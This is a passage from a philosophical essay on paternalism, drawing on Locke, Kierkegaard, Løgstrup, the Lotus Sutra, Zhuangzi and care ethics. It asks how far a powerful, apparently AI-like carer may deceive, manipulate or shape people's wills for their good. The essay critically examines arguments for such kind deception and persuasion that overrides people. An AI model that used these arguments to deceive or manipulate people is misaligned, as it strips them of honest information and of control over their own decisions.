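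Locke's argument from the disagreement of rulers depends on their not knowing which religion is true. A ruler who did know could accept everything Locke says about other rulers and still enforce the true religion. Locke's argument that rulers have no authority over religious belief would still apply to that ruler, but it rests partly on his claim that people cannot believe on command.

Goldie also finds in the *Letter* the idea that sincerely searching for truth is worth more than holding it by luck or outward conformity. If so, a carer that simply implanted true beliefs would do people less good than it supposed. But the search, like the climber's choosing, would then be one good that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Locke himself refused toleration to atheists because he thought nobody could trust them to keep a promise.

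The Catholic Church later adopted a principle against religious coercion that applies even when force works. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council's declaration *Dignitatis Humanae* based a right to religious freedom on human dignity. The bishops still believed that Catholicism is true, but they held that people keep this right even if they neglect their duty to seek the truth. By their principle, Augustine had no right to coerce the converts, even if his doctrine was true and conversion left them better off.

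### Why Christians gave up coercion

Christians could have reached this conclusion from their own sources, and some did early. Augustine started out against coercion. Locke wrote as a devout Christian, and Goldie thinks his underlying question was which means Christians may use to bring others to the truth. Augustine had explained the apostles' restraint by the lack of Christian kings, but Locke points out that Christ could have converted people with armies of angels and sent out unarmed preachers instead. The Gospels therefore gave Christians an example of someone who had unlimited power and chose not to use it.

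But that example had been available for well over a thousand years, and churches that could coerce people had usually done so. Being persecuted did not reliably make them tolerant either. Goldie recalls that Calvin burned Michael Servetus for heresy, and that English Presbyterians, who had suffered under the Church of England, loudly demanded the suppression of more radical sects during the Civil Wars.

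By Locke's time, no church was strong everywhere. An English Protestant who wanted his king to enforce the true religion had to expect the French king to do the same for Catholicism. This gave Locke an argument that could reach even people with no sympathy for dissenters. If every ruler could use force against religious error, some would use it against those people's fellow believers. The argument appeals to reciprocity of exchange. Goldie calls it the "reciprocity" argument, or the "Alpine" argument because religious truth seemed to change from one side of the Alps to the other.

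These causes are hard to separate. The arguments from the Gospels were sincere, and a purely strategic truce would not explain why many believers came to think coercion was wrong even where they were safe. Still, the timing suggests that those arguments persuaded more people once persecution had become dangerous to their own side. Similarly, by 1965 few governments were willing to enforce Catholic doctrine. This history is therefore little reassurance about a carer with no rivals, which could read the same Gospels but would have no retaliation to fear.

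### Should love aim at another person's good?

Some modern philosophers in the Kantian tradition trace the trouble to the idea that love seeks to benefit people. David Velleman, whom Stern and Watts discuss in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, says that a lover made up of urges to care, share, please and impress would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". He models love on respect. In his view, to love someone is to appreciate their value as a person, and this attitude does not in itself aim at any result.

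Kyla Ebels-Duggan criticises what she calls the benefactor view, which holds that loving people means being concerned for their well-being. Harry Frankfurt, who defends this view, takes parents' love for infants as the standard case. Infants have no plans of their own for their parents to respect, so anyone who loves adults in the same way is likely to manage their lives.

If Velleman is right, love itself gives a carer no reason to override anyone. Stern and Watts object that this view of love leaves out too much. People are needy as well as valuable, and someone who loves a wounded man has to notice his wounds and do something about them. They add that if love responds only to the humanity everyone shares, it is hard to see how it can be love for a particular person. Velleman could answer that a lover may help the wounded man for some other reason, such as a duty to relieve suffering. But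 then the helper is again aiming at the man's good and needs to know how far to go in pursuing it.

### Kierkegaard's hidden helper

Stern and Watts prefer two Danish writers who keep care at the centre of love and look for limits within it. Søren Kierkegaard, in *Works of Love* (1847), thought that love goes wrong when one person takes God's place in another's life, or lets the other take God's place in their own. God must therefore be "the middle term" between them. Each then sees the other as an equal, just as needy before God, and neither can be everything to the other. This equality does not depend on strength, so a king and a beggar have it even if the beggar can do nothing for or against the king.

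Augustine believed in the same God but drew almost the opposite lesson. He took God's treatment of Paul as a model for how the Church should treat the Donatists, which looks very much like the mistake Kierkegaard warns against. Belief in a higher authority therefore restrains carers only if they place themselves under it alongside the people they look after, and it can make them more dangerous if they think they act on its behalf. A carer that recognised nothing above itself would need some other reason to regard weaker people as its equals.

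Kierkegaard sums up the aim of loving help as enabling someone "to stand alone—by another's help". On Stern and Watts's reading, the helper should neither let others become too dependent nor pander to their selfishness. Kierkegaard also criticises domineering people who want to make everyone fit their own pattern. The philosopher Theodor Adorno complained that Kierkegaard expects helpers to lead others towards loving God but never says concretely what that means. Stern and Watts reply that Kierkegaard deliberately leaves this open so that people can work it out for themselves.

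A carer with this aim would try to make itself unnecessary, which the humanoids could never do because their function is to serve forever. But the aim can also be paternalistic. Suppose a woman asks her rich brother for a loan, and he refuses because he thinks she ought to learn to manage without him. He is entitled to keep his money, but he is acting on his own idea of what is good for her, and she may reasonably think that one loan would not have made her dependent.

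Kierkegaard's model of a helper is Socrates, who taught by asking questions. He calls Socrates a "noble rogue" for seeing that anyone who wants to free another person must be able to "make himself hidden". His reason seems to be that people who know how much they owe a helper will keep depending on him.

Hidden help can also keep people dependent. A mathematics teacher might ask a pupil questions until she finds a proof, and an uncle might secretly buy his niece's paintings through a gallery so that she goes on believing she can live by her art. Both the pupil and the niece feel that they are standing on their own. If the pupil later realises how carefully the teacher steered her, she still has a proof she can check, but if the niece finds out about her uncle, she learns that he could have ended her career at any time. By misleading her about a central choice in her life, he has overridden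 her, however kindly.

Dworkin asks whether a hidden influence would stop working if the person learned of it, and this question separates the pupil's case well from that of Asimov's Machines. The pupil is independent because her ability no longer relies on the teacher, and she would be just as independent if he had explained his method at the start. The Machines are as well hidden as any helper could be, yet the people they rule only imagine that they run their own affairs. Kierkegaard has a point about helpers who advertise what they have done and use gratitude to keep control, but they could avoid this by asking for no thanks, without concealing anything. A powerful carer should probably adopt Kierkegaard's aim of making the other person independent without following his advice to hide the help.

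### Løgstrup's limit

*Works of Love* includes a discourse on how people who have nothing to give can still be merciful. K. E. Løgstrup, in *The Ethical Demand* (1956), is more concerned with power. He writes that nobody has anything to do with another person without "holding something of that person's life in their hands". That something may be as small as a passing mood or as large as whether the person's life flourishes. Løgstrup thinks this power comes with a demand to use it for the other person's good.

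The demand is one-sided. In *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, a review of two books on Løgstrup, Darwall explains that the person in need has no right to make the demand, and that nobody has standing to make claims on anyone else. Løgstrup reasons that God gave everyone life as a gift, so no one has a basis for a claim.

The demand is also silent, meaning that it differs from whatever the other person asks for. Stern and Watts explain that, for Løgstrup, people who simply do as others ask often make life easier for themselves, because they avoid a confrontation and flatter the other person. A good helper must therefore sometimes know better than the person they are helping. This seems to invite paternalism, and Løgstrup himself raises the worry that it encourages encroachment, in which the helper tries to take over the other person's will or responsibility.

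Løgstrup argues that nobody may try to rob another person of their independence, "even for their own sake". Suppose a friend is about to leave a secure job to open a restaurant, and asks you to guarantee the lease. Løgstrup would not want you to sign just because she asked. If you think the plan will ruin her, you should tell her so, and you may refuse to sign. But you may not phone the landlord behind her back to make sure she loses the premises.

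Løgstrup did not expect helpers and the people they help to disagree constantly. Someone helping a stranger who is having a heart attack does not need to ask whether the stranger shares their idea of a good life. Where people do disagree, he wants them to allow that they may be wrong, and to talk until the other person can accept a standard voluntarily. He is particularly wary of ideology, by which he means an understanding of life that someone tries to impose on others. His example is a Christianity so intent on winning converts for a particular church that people become objects in its cause. Augustine is open to this charge when he weighs the number of towns the laws have saved against the number of Donatists who killed themselves, though he clearly also rejoices over individual converts.

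Stern and Watts think this answers Velleman's worry, because a helper can aim at another person's good and still treat that person's will as a boundary. Darwall is less satisfied because, as he reads Løgstrup, encroachment is wrong only because it often makes people worse off, not because it violates any legitimate claim of theirs. He points out that if you ask him for a light and he lights your cigarette, he acts for your sake in one sense, even though he thinks smoking harms you. He is deferring to your authority over your own life, and Løgstrup's account has no obvious place for such deference.

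Løgstrup's wording is stronger than Darwall allows. Løgstrup says that responsibility for others can *never* consist in taking over a responsibility that is theirs, which does not sound like a remark about what usually turns out badly. But Darwall is right that Løgstrup does not base the limit on any claim of the person it protects. If you telephoned the landlord, your friend could say that you failed to meet the demand, but not that you violated her rights, except in a legal sense that Løgstrup seems to regard as mere convention. A carer that did not believe life was a gift might see no reason to observe the limit.

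In later work Løgstrup came to see duty as a poor substitute for spontaneous compassion. He contrasts the Good Samaritan, who helps the wounded man out of love, with a "Kantian Samaritan" who is tempted to pass by and helps because he ought to. Løgstrup says duty appears when someone is "wriggling out of the situation". This describes indifference well, but paternalists have the opposite fault, since they are eager to help and their compassion is spontaneous. If a sense of duty is useful only to people who would rather not help, eager helpers cannot rely on it to know when to stop.

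### A carer that could shape wills

Løgstrup's limit also rests partly on the factual claim that we hold other people's well-being in our hands but not their will. According to Stern and Watts, people who act as though they held another person's will are trying to gain more power over that person, when they should use the power they already have for that person's good.

Even among ordinary people this line is hard to draw. Løgstrup's examples of what we hold include a passing mood and a disgust that we can deepen or remove, and both can affect what someone decides. A nurse who cheers up a frightened patient before asking whether he wants an operation influences his will without taking it over, because she makes him more likely to say yes.

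Løgstrup's factual claim would be false of a carer that could reliably bring people to want whatever it chose. Such a carer would already have power over the will, and Løgstrup says that those who have power over others must use it for those others' good. The carer could therefore conclude that it ought to shape people's wills, and shape them well. Locke's claim that force cannot produce belief would also fail here, because he too relied on a limit to what human beings can do to one another.

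That leaves Løgstrup's statement about responsibility. If the decision about the restaurant is your friend's, it stays hers even if you know exactly how to change her mind. This does not depend on anyone's weakness, but it requires some account of what makes the decision hers. Darwall and the Second Vatican Council can appeal to her authority or her dignity. Løgstrup denies that she has any claim of her own. He could say that people live better when they carry their own responsibilities, but a carer might decide that this matters less than saving her from ruin.

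It is also unclear how such a carer could leave the decision to her. Most people can stay out of a friend's decision by keeping quiet. But this carer would know what she would do if it spoke or stayed silent, and which arguments, in which order, would change her mind, so whatever it does, it knowingly picks the outcome. Løgstrup's advice to talk things over does not remove the difficulty, because the carer could hold a courteous and open discussion while knowing from the start how it would end. This possibility seems less remote now that researchers measure how well AI systems persuade people.

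Kierkegaard's aim is more useful here than Løgstrup's boundary. A carer that cannot avoid influencing your friend can still choose how to do it. It could tell her how many new restaurants fail, show her where to check the figure, and warn her how it expects its words to affect her. Or it could bring up her father's bankruptcy late at night, when she is tired and likely to give in. Either might keep her in her job, but only the honest warning would leave her better able to disagree with the carer next time. That ability would still depend on the carer's choice of method, and she could not stop it from choosing differently.

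## Kind deception in the Lotus Sutra and the seabird in Zhuangzi

Kierkegaard's hidden helper keeps quiet about how much he has done for someone. In the Lotus Sutra, two fathers go further and save their children by telling them things that are not true. The sutra is one of the most popular scriptures of Mahayana Buddhism, the branch whose followers aim to become buddhas and free all beings from suffering. Its Buddha has unlimited compassion and never mistakes what people need, so he is closer than any human guardian to a carer who knows best. The carers in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi* are just as kind but know much less.

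### The carts and the medicine

In the third chapter of Wisdom Library's *The Lotus Sutra*, a rich old man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He is strong enough to carry them out, but the only door is narrow and he fears some will fall and burn. He shouts at them to run, but they do not know what a fire is and only run back and forth looking at him. He knows what toys they like, so he tells them carts drawn by sheep, deer and oxen are waiting outside, and they push one another through the door. When they ask for the carts, he gives each child a much grander one, covered in jewels and drawn by a white ox.

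The parable is about small children, but it is meant to reassure the Buddha's disciple Shariputra, an accomplished monk. The Buddha explains to him that the burning house is the world of birth, illness and death, and that everyone in it is the Buddha's child. The promised carts are three religious paths he has taught, though there is really only one, which leads to becoming a buddha. Shariputra believed he had already attained nirvana, the final release from suffering. He now learns that he has not, and that the Buddha taught lesser goals because not everyone could accept the greatest one.

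The father in the sixteenth chapter is a physician who comes home to find that his sons have drunk poison. Some take his antidote. The others are too confused to take it, although they had asked him to cure them, according to the translation in 500 Yojanas' *Day 21*. He tells them he is old and will die soon, leaves the medicine with them and goes abroad. Then he sends a messenger to tell them he is dead. The sons think nobody is left to love and protect them, and in the version in 500 Yojanas' *Tao-sheng*, their constant sadness brings them back to their right minds. They take the medicine and recover, and the father comes home.

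The Buddha compares this with his own death. In the translation in Tricycle, he "speaks of passing into extinction" although he does not really pass away, because people who long to see him will start working to improve themselves. The lie seems to succeed by taking away a protector the sons could rely on. The humanoids could never have told it, since they would not let anyone believe they had gone. But the lie also makes the sons grieve for a father who is alive.

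### The sutra's defence

The Buddha asks Shariputra whether the father in the parable of the burning house deceived his children. Shariputra says no, because the father saved their lives and gave them marvellous carts. He adds that the father would not have deceived them even if he had given them no carts, because he had already decided to rescue them by skilful means. The Buddha agrees. At the start of the physician's chapter, the Buddha tells his audience three times to believe his true words. He later defends the buddhas in a similar way, saying that what they do is "true and not false" because they act to save living beings.

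The children lost nothing by trusting their father, since he gave them ox carts. But what he told them was still false, because he had said that three kinds of cart were already standing outside. The messenger's report is also false, and Cheung (2015), in *Ethical Implications of Upāya-Kauśalya*, says that the physician clearly told the messenger to lie. The only defence left is the father's motive. Augustine thought that only good could grow from the root of love, and Shariputra comes close to saying that nothing false can. If Shariputra is right, no kind person has ever deceived anyone. Love of All Wisdom's *Of noble lies and skill in means* (2009) prefers Plato's phrase "noble lie", because it describes more clearly what the fathers are doing.

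Perhaps the sutra means only that the father did not betray his children, which is surely right. He still overrode them, but hardly anyone would object, because they were small, the fire was real and he had first warned them plainly. Treating Shariputra the same way is harder to justify.

Shariputra is delighted. His approval counts for more than Sledge's, since he remembers what he used to believe and knows how the Buddha misled him. But the Buddha has just told him that he will become a buddha, and the same chapter says that people who disparage the sutra spend an aeon in hell and come back as starving dogs that everyone despises. The Buddha presents this as the result of their own errors and does not threaten to inflict it himself. Even so, a monk who thought the three paths had been a trick could hardly say so without becoming one of the people the sutra describes as too ignorant to understand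 it.

### Who may use skilful means

"Skilful means" translates the Sanskrit *upāya-kauśalya*, the ability to fit a teaching to its listener. It need not involve a false statement. In an older Buddhist story, a woman named Kisa Gotami carries her dead child from door to door asking for medicine. The Buddha tells her to bring him a mustard seed from a house where nobody has died. Every house has mustard seeds, but every family has lost someone, and she gradually accepts that her child is dead. Cheung thinks the Buddha did mislead her, because he meant her to believe that the search could succeed. But what she learned was true, and she found it out for herself, like a pupil whose teacher leads her to a proof.

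In the parables, a teacher who uses skilful means must act out of compassion, understand the listener well enough to know what will work, and bring about a good that the listener will later recognise. Cheung points out that the helpers in these stories always reveal afterwards what they were doing. The uncle who secretly buys his niece's paintings would fail this test if he never told her.

Some scholars also restrict who may use the method. Cheung quotes Peggy Morgan, who says it belongs to "those already perfect in ethics and insight", and Damien Keown, who thinks the stories call for interpretation "rather than simple imitation". The Skill in Means Sutra describes bodhisattvas, people on the way to becoming buddhas, who break ordinary moral rules to help others. It ends with an instruction to keep the text from people of little merit.

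This caution is understandable. Cheung mentions the Tibetan teacher Chögyam Trungpa, who had two of his students forcibly stripped. A defender could call that skilful means too, by arguing that it freed the students from attachment to social convention.

Cheung nevertheless thinks that ordinary people can learn from the parables if they ask whether they know how to help and whether they know the person they are helping. While working for an Italian aid organisation in Zambia in the 1970s, Ernesto Sirolli helped teach local people to grow tomatoes in their fertile soil. Hippos ate the whole crop overnight, and the Zambians explained that this was why they did not farm there. Sirolli later founded an organisation that goes only where people invite it.

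Cheung's own test case is a friend who smokes, keeps putting off quitting, and has fallen for a man you both know. You could tell her that he refuses to date smokers, although you know he does not mind, and she would probably quit. Cheung concludes that whether you should lie to her depends on your assessment of her.

That answer leaves her with little protection. Most people should keep quiet, because they might be wrong about her or damage the friendship. Someone who knew that she would quit and later laugh about the lie would have neither reason to keep quiet. A better carer can more reliably meet the conditions of compassion, insight and later gratitude, so these conditions allow the best carers to deceive the most.

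### Are ordinary people like the insane?

In *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra*, Goodman (2011) tries to explain why the sutra moves so easily from children to monks. He calls paternalism weak when it coerces or deceives people who are not fully rational, and strong when it does so to normal adults. (Gerald Dworkin uses the same terms to distinguish correcting errors of fact from correcting values.) Goodman says the parables look like weak paternalism, but people today would regard the practices they are meant to justify as strong paternalism. He explains that Mahayana Buddhists consider ordinary people so irrational that they are relevantly similar to the insane. If that is true, the Buddha deceived Shariputra for the same reason that the physician deceived his poisoned sons.

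As Goodman presents it, Kant's opposition to paternalism relies on an obligation to see other people as rational. Goodman argues that recent psychology supports the sutra's view of human beings and makes Kant's less plausible. He does not conclude that governments may deceive their citizens, because he thinks politicians are not qualified to hold such power. But he says some spiritual teachers may be permitted to deceive students for the students' benefit.

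The psychological evidence is not enough to support this argument. Cheung cites work on smoking and other habits, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's view that people choose badly when the effects are slow and feedback is poor, as in choosing between fruit and ice cream. This is good evidence that normal adults make predictable mistakes. But most smokers know that cigarettes kill people, while the children in the burning house did not know what a fire was. An adult who can understand a warning and still choose badly is also not much like a man out of his mind with poison.

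Goodman himself notes that Kant's obligation can be read in several ways. If it is a rule about how to treat people, not a prediction of how well they reason, experiments showing that they reason badly cannot refute it. Similarly, a court presumes a defendant innocent without believing that most defendants are.

The comparison with insanity also removes the protection that autonomy gives adults, because by a buddha's standards everyone falls short of basic autonomy. That includes politicians, which is why Goodman does not trust them, and presumably most spiritual teachers. His limit therefore works well against human rulers, but it would not restrain a ruler that had a buddha's insight or merely believed it did. This is a problem for proposals to train AI on Buddhist compassion.

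### A father who wants his children to catch up

Gene Reeves reads the parables more favourably in *The Parable of the Vehicles* (2026). He compares the Buddha to any teacher, who has to use appropriate means to lead others to realise their own potential. He has good grounds for this in the sutra, where the ox cart stands for becoming a buddha, so the children end up with what their father has. The Buddha also tells Shariputra that he will one day have a land and disciples of his own. On this reading, the inequality between the carer and the person cared for is supposed to end, as it does when children grow up, whereas the humanoids planned no such end for anyone.

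But Shariputra will have to wait for more aeons than anyone can count. The Buddha also says he "will not allow anyone to attain nirvana merely for himself", so a monk who has practised for years to gain only his own release cannot have it. The children were happy to receive a bigger cart than the one they asked for, but this monk may have understood both goals and preferred his own release. In Dworkin's terms, the Buddha would then be correcting the monk's values as well as his factual beliefs.

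Reeves also questions whether the ideal carer needs nobody. Buddhism Today's *Appropriate Means* contrasts the sutra with the Christian idea of completely selfless love, which it connects with a God too perfect to want anything. From the sutra's perspective, this is a false ideal. In another of the sutra's parables, a rich father who represents the Buddha feels his life is incomplete while his poor son is away.

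The father's need for his son does not give the son any power, although the carer who needs nothing may be less of a danger than it seemed if even a buddha needs the people he looks after. The son does not recognise his father, who hires him as a labourer and conceals for years that they are related. The father's longing may even strengthen his motive for deceiving him, because he wants his son at home whether or not the son wants to be there.

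### What a Buddhist carer may not do

Older Buddhist texts are stricter about truth. In the Abhaya Sutta, the Buddha says only what is true and beneficial, and waits for the right time to say it. Cheung quotes the translator Thanissaro Bhikkhu, who observes that the text leaves out statements that are untrue but beneficial. Treated as a rule, this would forbid the physician's message even if it saved his sons. It is the firmest limit on kind deception in these sources, though it covers only false statements. A teacher who followed it could still choose which truths to tell, or send a grieving woman to look for a seed that does not exist. Mahayana Buddhists may not feel bound by it, since the Lotus Sutra presents itself as a higher teaching than the ones before it.

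Readers often cite another early discourse, the Kalama Sutta, in support of independent judgement. In it the Buddha advises villagers confused by rival preachers not to accept a teaching just because tradition or a respected teacher supports it, and to see for themselves whether it leads to harm or benefit. This advice helps people resist a bad teacher, but it concerns only which teachings to accept. A carer could endorse all of it and still interfere when the villagers judged badly.

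A third possible limit comes from what Buddhists think awakening is. Keown writes in *Buddhism and Medical Ethics* that anyone who follows the Eightfold Path can repeat the founder's transformation, but that this requires particular habits and a certain kind of character. Nobody can acquire habits for someone else. This may be why the Buddha, like the father, does not use his strength. He tells Shariputra that if he relied on his powers alone, without skilful means, it would be "impossible to save them".

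That limit rules out carrying people to enlightenment, but it still allows a teacher to trick them into taking the first step. Like Locke's argument that force cannot convince, it depends on which methods work. If a carer could implant the right habits directly, the limit would disappear, unless Buddhists also held that the effort itself is valuable.

Kubo (2006), in *Why do Discriminatory and Exclusive Expressions Appear in the Lotus Sutra?*, finds the sutra appealing because it entrusts personal and social benefit to human beings themselves. Kubo then asks why it would do so if their own intentions and desires constantly mislead them. Goodman starts from the same low opinion of ordinary people but sees it as a reason to deceive them. The sutra supports both readings, but in the parables the father keeps the decisions to himself until the children are safe.

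### The seabird and Hundun

The *Zhuangzi* expresses much less confidence in carers. It collects writings by the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, of the late fourth century BC, and by others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zhuangzi*. *Zhuangzi's "Difference Stories" and Patient Moral Relativism* (Brys, 2024) quotes the relevant stories, including one from the eighteenth chapter in which a seabird lands outside the capital of Lu. The Marquis of Lu takes it to the temple in his chariot, has musicians play for it and offers it wine and the best cuts of meat. The bird looks on with glazed eyes, does not dare to eat or drink, and dies after three days. The marquis had tried to nourish it with what nourished him, when he should have let it roost in the forest, eat eels and minnows, and settle wherever it wanted.

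The seventh chapter ends with the death of Hundun, the emperor of the middle region. The emperors of the southern and northern seas sometimes met in his territory, and they wanted to repay him for always being a good host. They noticed that all men have seven holes for seeing, hearing, eating and breathing, but that Hundun had none, so they drilled one in him each day. On the seventh day he died. *Empathy in the Zhuangzi* calls this a "misbegotten kindness" and treats both stories as failures to understand another being.

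A carer's ignorance is one of the four grounds of restraint. The marquis's ignorance was extreme, but it didn't restrain him because he was unaware of it. In the earlier example, the carer could list what the climb might be worth to the climber and work out an average. It would not have occurred to the marquis that a banquet might be bad for his guest. He could have learned this when the bird refused food for three days, but only if he had first considered that it might be a different kind of guest.

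Hundun's death also counts against the idea that exchange protects people from paternalism. All three friends were emperors, and the two visitors depended on Hundun's hospitality and felt that they owed him something. They started drilling out of gratitude. Reciprocity gave them a reason to treat him well, but no knowledge of what that would involve. If he had been able to object, his power to withdraw his hospitality might have stopped them, but the story does not say that they asked him.

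### Huang's ethics of difference

The philosopher Yong Huang bases an ethical theory on these stories. Huang (2011) argues that the *Zhuangzi* contains a virtue ethics whose most important virtue is respect for different ways of life. Elsewhere he calls this view an "ethics of difference". The marquis followed the golden rule, which is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. Huang replaces it with the "moral copper rule", which is to treat others as they would like you to treat them. In his view, whether an action is right or wrong depends on the standard of the person it affects.

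People sometimes want things because they are drunk or misinformed, so Huang counts only rational desires. According to Brys, Huang requires that the person know about the alternatives, be able to compare them, and base the desire on that knowledge and reasoning. The children in the burning house know nothing about the alternative to staying inside, so their wish to go on playing would not count. The smoker presumably has a rational desire to quit, but that does not settle whether she would want you to lie to her about it.

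Huang's third story is about Bo Le, a famous horse trainer who brands, bridles and starves his horses until more than half of them are dead. The survivors learn to wriggle out of the yoke, spit out the bit and gnaw through the reins. Bo Le is not a benevolent carer, but well-meaning carers can have a similar effect on those they control. By the end of Williamson's story, for example, Underhill has learned to tell the humanoids that he is perfectly happy.

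Brys doubts that the stories support Huang's theory. The *Zhuangzi* says that the marquis wanted to nourish a bird and used a method that does not nourish birds, but it never says that he did anything morally wrong. It does condemn Bo Le for teaching horses to cheat and steal, but it does not say that he wronged them by going against what they wanted.

The setting of the seabird story strengthens Brys's case. Confucius tells it because his student Yan Hui is leaving to reform the ruler of Qi by lecturing him about the sage kings. Confucius fears that the lectures will only confuse the ruler and end in disaster, because Yan Hui has not fitted his message to his listener, as skilful means would have taught him to do. The father in the Lotus Sutra succeeds because he knows which toys his children like, while the marquis fails because he does not know what seabirds eat. Read in this way, both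 books show that a carer should study the other party closely, and they differ mainly in that the *Zhuangzi* is more pessimistic about whether anyone will.

Huang's ethics may still be good even if Zhuangzi did not hold it, but Brys notes that it is unsettled on one point. Huang usually judges an action by what the recipient wants or thinks, but sometimes by the recipient's nature. For the bird this makes little difference, since it wants to live as seabirds naturally do. People's wishes can differ from their natures, and a carer may claim to understand a woman's nature better than she does, just as the humanoids could say that human beings are by nature fragile.

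### A keeper who understands seabirds

Suppose the marquis had employed a keeper who knew everything about seabirds. She would not have served the bird wine. She might have released it, as the story recommends, but she might also have built a huge aviary over a lake, stocked it with eels and minnows, and kept out the hawks. The bird might have lived longer there than in the wild. The story's reason against an aviary is that seabirds do well when they can settle wherever they want, but the keeper already knows this and has decided that safety from hawks matters more. Zhuangzi's doubt therefore protects the bird from the marquis but not from her.

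The *Zhuangzi* also contains a story that supports the carer's position. When captors took Lady Li, a border guard's daughter, to the state of Jin, she wept until her collar was soaked. Once she was living in the palace, sharing the king's bed and eating fine meat, she regretted her tears. Zhuangzi uses her to ask how anyone knows that the dead do not regret having clung to life, and Huang and Brys agree that the passage is not about how to treat people. Still, it shows that we can doubt even a person's own opinion about what is good for them. If Lady Li was wrong about the palace, a confident carer could argue that others who weep may be wrong too.

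Huang's rule gives better protection than doubt does, because under it even a carer with perfect knowledge must go by what the other person wants. If the climber has considered the alternatives and still wants to climb, the carer should let her, whether the risk of death is 1% or 50%. But someone has to decide whether her desire is rational. Huang's conditions are modest, and most adults would meet them for most decisions. A carer with the low opinion of ordinary people that Goodman finds in the Lotus Sutra would think almost nobody met them, and so could accept Huang's rule in full and still keep her off the mountain.

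## Care ethics and the demand that care be accepted

Huang's rule requires somebody to judge whether a person's wishes are rational. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that feminist writers began in the 1980s, offers a check that seems harder for a carer to get around. Some leading care ethicists hold that looking after a person is good care only if that person accepts it as care.

Care ethicists need such a check more than most, because they tend to give less weight to the usual reasons for leaving other adults alone. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, quotes the philosopher Stephanie Collins, whose survey of the field found that care ethicists generally think other moral theories make too much of respect, non-interference and tit-for-tat reciprocity.

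### Starting from dependence

Many theories of justice start with independent adults and treat everyone else as an exception. The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay starts with her daughter Sesha, who at forty loved music, bathing and company but could not speak, read or do anything for herself without help. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) argues that a morality of exchanges between equals offers little to Sesha, or to anyone else who is very young, ill or frail. She quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who thought that treating children as future adults, and the dying as their earlier, stronger selves, was a pretence of equality. The pretence may protect weak people, but it hides the question of how the strong should treat them.

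Kittay thinks this pretence also encourages paternalism. If autonomy is the norm for everyone, a carer seems to have only two options, to defer to a person's choices or to make them for her, and anyone who cannot make her own choices has them made for her. Kittay proposes cooperative, respectful and attentive relations instead. Suppose Sesha's carer is choosing some music. Sesha cannot name a piece, but the carer can put one on, watch her face and try another. This works well for music, where a wrong guess wastes a few minutes, but attentiveness does not settle who decides whether to operate.

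Nel Noddings, one of the founders of care ethics, calls the carer's state of mind engrossment, in which attention moves from oneself to the other person. In a passage Engster quotes in *Care Theory and Moral Law*, she says a carer considers the other's point of view, "his objective needs, and what he expects of us". The Marquis of Lu might have saved his seabird by doing this. But needs and expectations can conflict, and Noddings elsewhere allows a carer to refuse a request that seems unwise, as long as the carer tries to preserve the relationship.

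Refusing a request is normally much milder than overriding a choice, but the difference shrinks when one person depends on another for everything. For example, if a woman cannot reach the biscuits herself, a carer who refuses to pass them is deciding whether she eats them.

The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases. Someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it and does the work, and then the cared-for person responds. As Bennett explains, Tronto at first wrote that this response was the only way to know whether the care had met the need, but later accepted that if the person could not respond, others could judge. The fourth phase is a good remedy for ignorance like the marquis's, but it helps less with a carer who notices a complaint and carries on, as the humanoids did when Aurora cried.

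Noddings goes further than Tronto and says that a relation counts as caring only if the cared-for person recognises it as caring. She also thinks this response gives the carer something in return. Mothers whose infants cannot respond normally, and teachers whose students do not respond, become exhausted, so even a baby contributes what she calls "genuine reciprocity". This is a surprising form of reciprocity of exchange, because a baby can do so little. Human carers therefore have a practical reason to mind how their care feels to the other person, which a carer that never tired would lack.

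### The price of being looked after

Anita Silvers, an American philosopher of disability, thought care was the wrong starting point. In *Reconciling Equality to Difference* (1995), she argues that putting caring or trust in the place of equality "reprises the repression of those already marginalized". Helpers can choose how they help, while the people they help mostly have to accept what they are given. A woman who needs help getting out of bed may be able to run her own life, but she learns to seem incapable and agreeable because that is how she gets treated well.

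The woman in this example gives way because she will need help again tomorrow, although nobody forbids her anything. Kenofer (2022) observes in *Revisioning Care Ethics as a Critical Framework* that care ethicists often warn against paternalism in passing but seldom examine it, and proposes defining it as control that one person exerts over another through their relationship. This definition fits Silvers's worry better than one based on separate acts of interference.

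The British writer Jenny Morris, who became disabled at 33, defines independence as control over how help is provided. In *Impairment and disability*, Morris (2001) rejects the idea that everybody depends on others in much the same way. Relying on someone for a bath differs from relying on a mechanic to service a car, because the person being bathed is frail and naked and has to trust someone strong and clothed. Morris still wants an ethics of care, but one that begins with human rights.

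Morris supports this with the example of a young man she met during her research. He had attended a residential school since he was four, and his parents, teachers and care staff all told her that he had no way of indicating yes or no. He slept for much of the day. When she visited him later at a day centre, he was awake, smiling and involved with the people around him. He looked straight at someone to say yes and looked away to say no. Morris credits carers who started from his right to communicate and searched for a way to make it possible. Nothing in her account suggests that the earlier carers were unkind, but because they believed he could not answer, he had no way to refuse what they did.

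Kittay fairly objects that the ideal of independence, if it means making one's own decisions, leaves out people like Sesha and can turn carers into mere instruments of somebody else's will. But Silvers is worried about people who can decide and whose carers make it hard for them to do so. An ethics modelled on Sesha could easily treat those people as more helpless than they are.

In *When Caring Is Just and Justice Is Caring*, Kittay (2001) relies largely on affection to protect people who really cannot speak for themselves. She grants that carers have enormous power over such people, and that the more stigmatised and voiceless a person is, the easier it is to betray her trust. She thinks watching carers closely enough to prevent this would be impractical in all but the most oppressive conditions. An emotional bond more often protects the person, because through it a good carer comes to see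 that person's interests as part of her own well-being.

Hume's weak creatures had to rely on this compassion. It does protect against neglect and cruelty, but it may encourage paternalism, since a carer who feels another person's misfortunes as her own has one more reason to stop that person from risking them.

### Care as an achievement

Kittay's later book, *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), answers the charge of paternalism more directly. She argues that good care needs "completion", meaning that the cared-for person endorses, explicitly or implicitly, the goods the carer provides. Engster points out in *Does Care Need Completing?* (2026) that, on this account, good care cannot be paternalistic by definition.

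Her argument, which Bennett sets out in detail, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Some verbs describe a task, such as "treat" or "hunt", and others an achievement, such as "cure" or "find". A doctor can treat a patient well for months without curing her. Kittay thinks that "care", in its full moral sense, describes an achievement too. Someone who mistakes vinegar for water and pours it on a plant means well but kills the plant. A person, unlike a plant, has a view of how she is being treated, so caring for her succeeds only if she takes it up as care.

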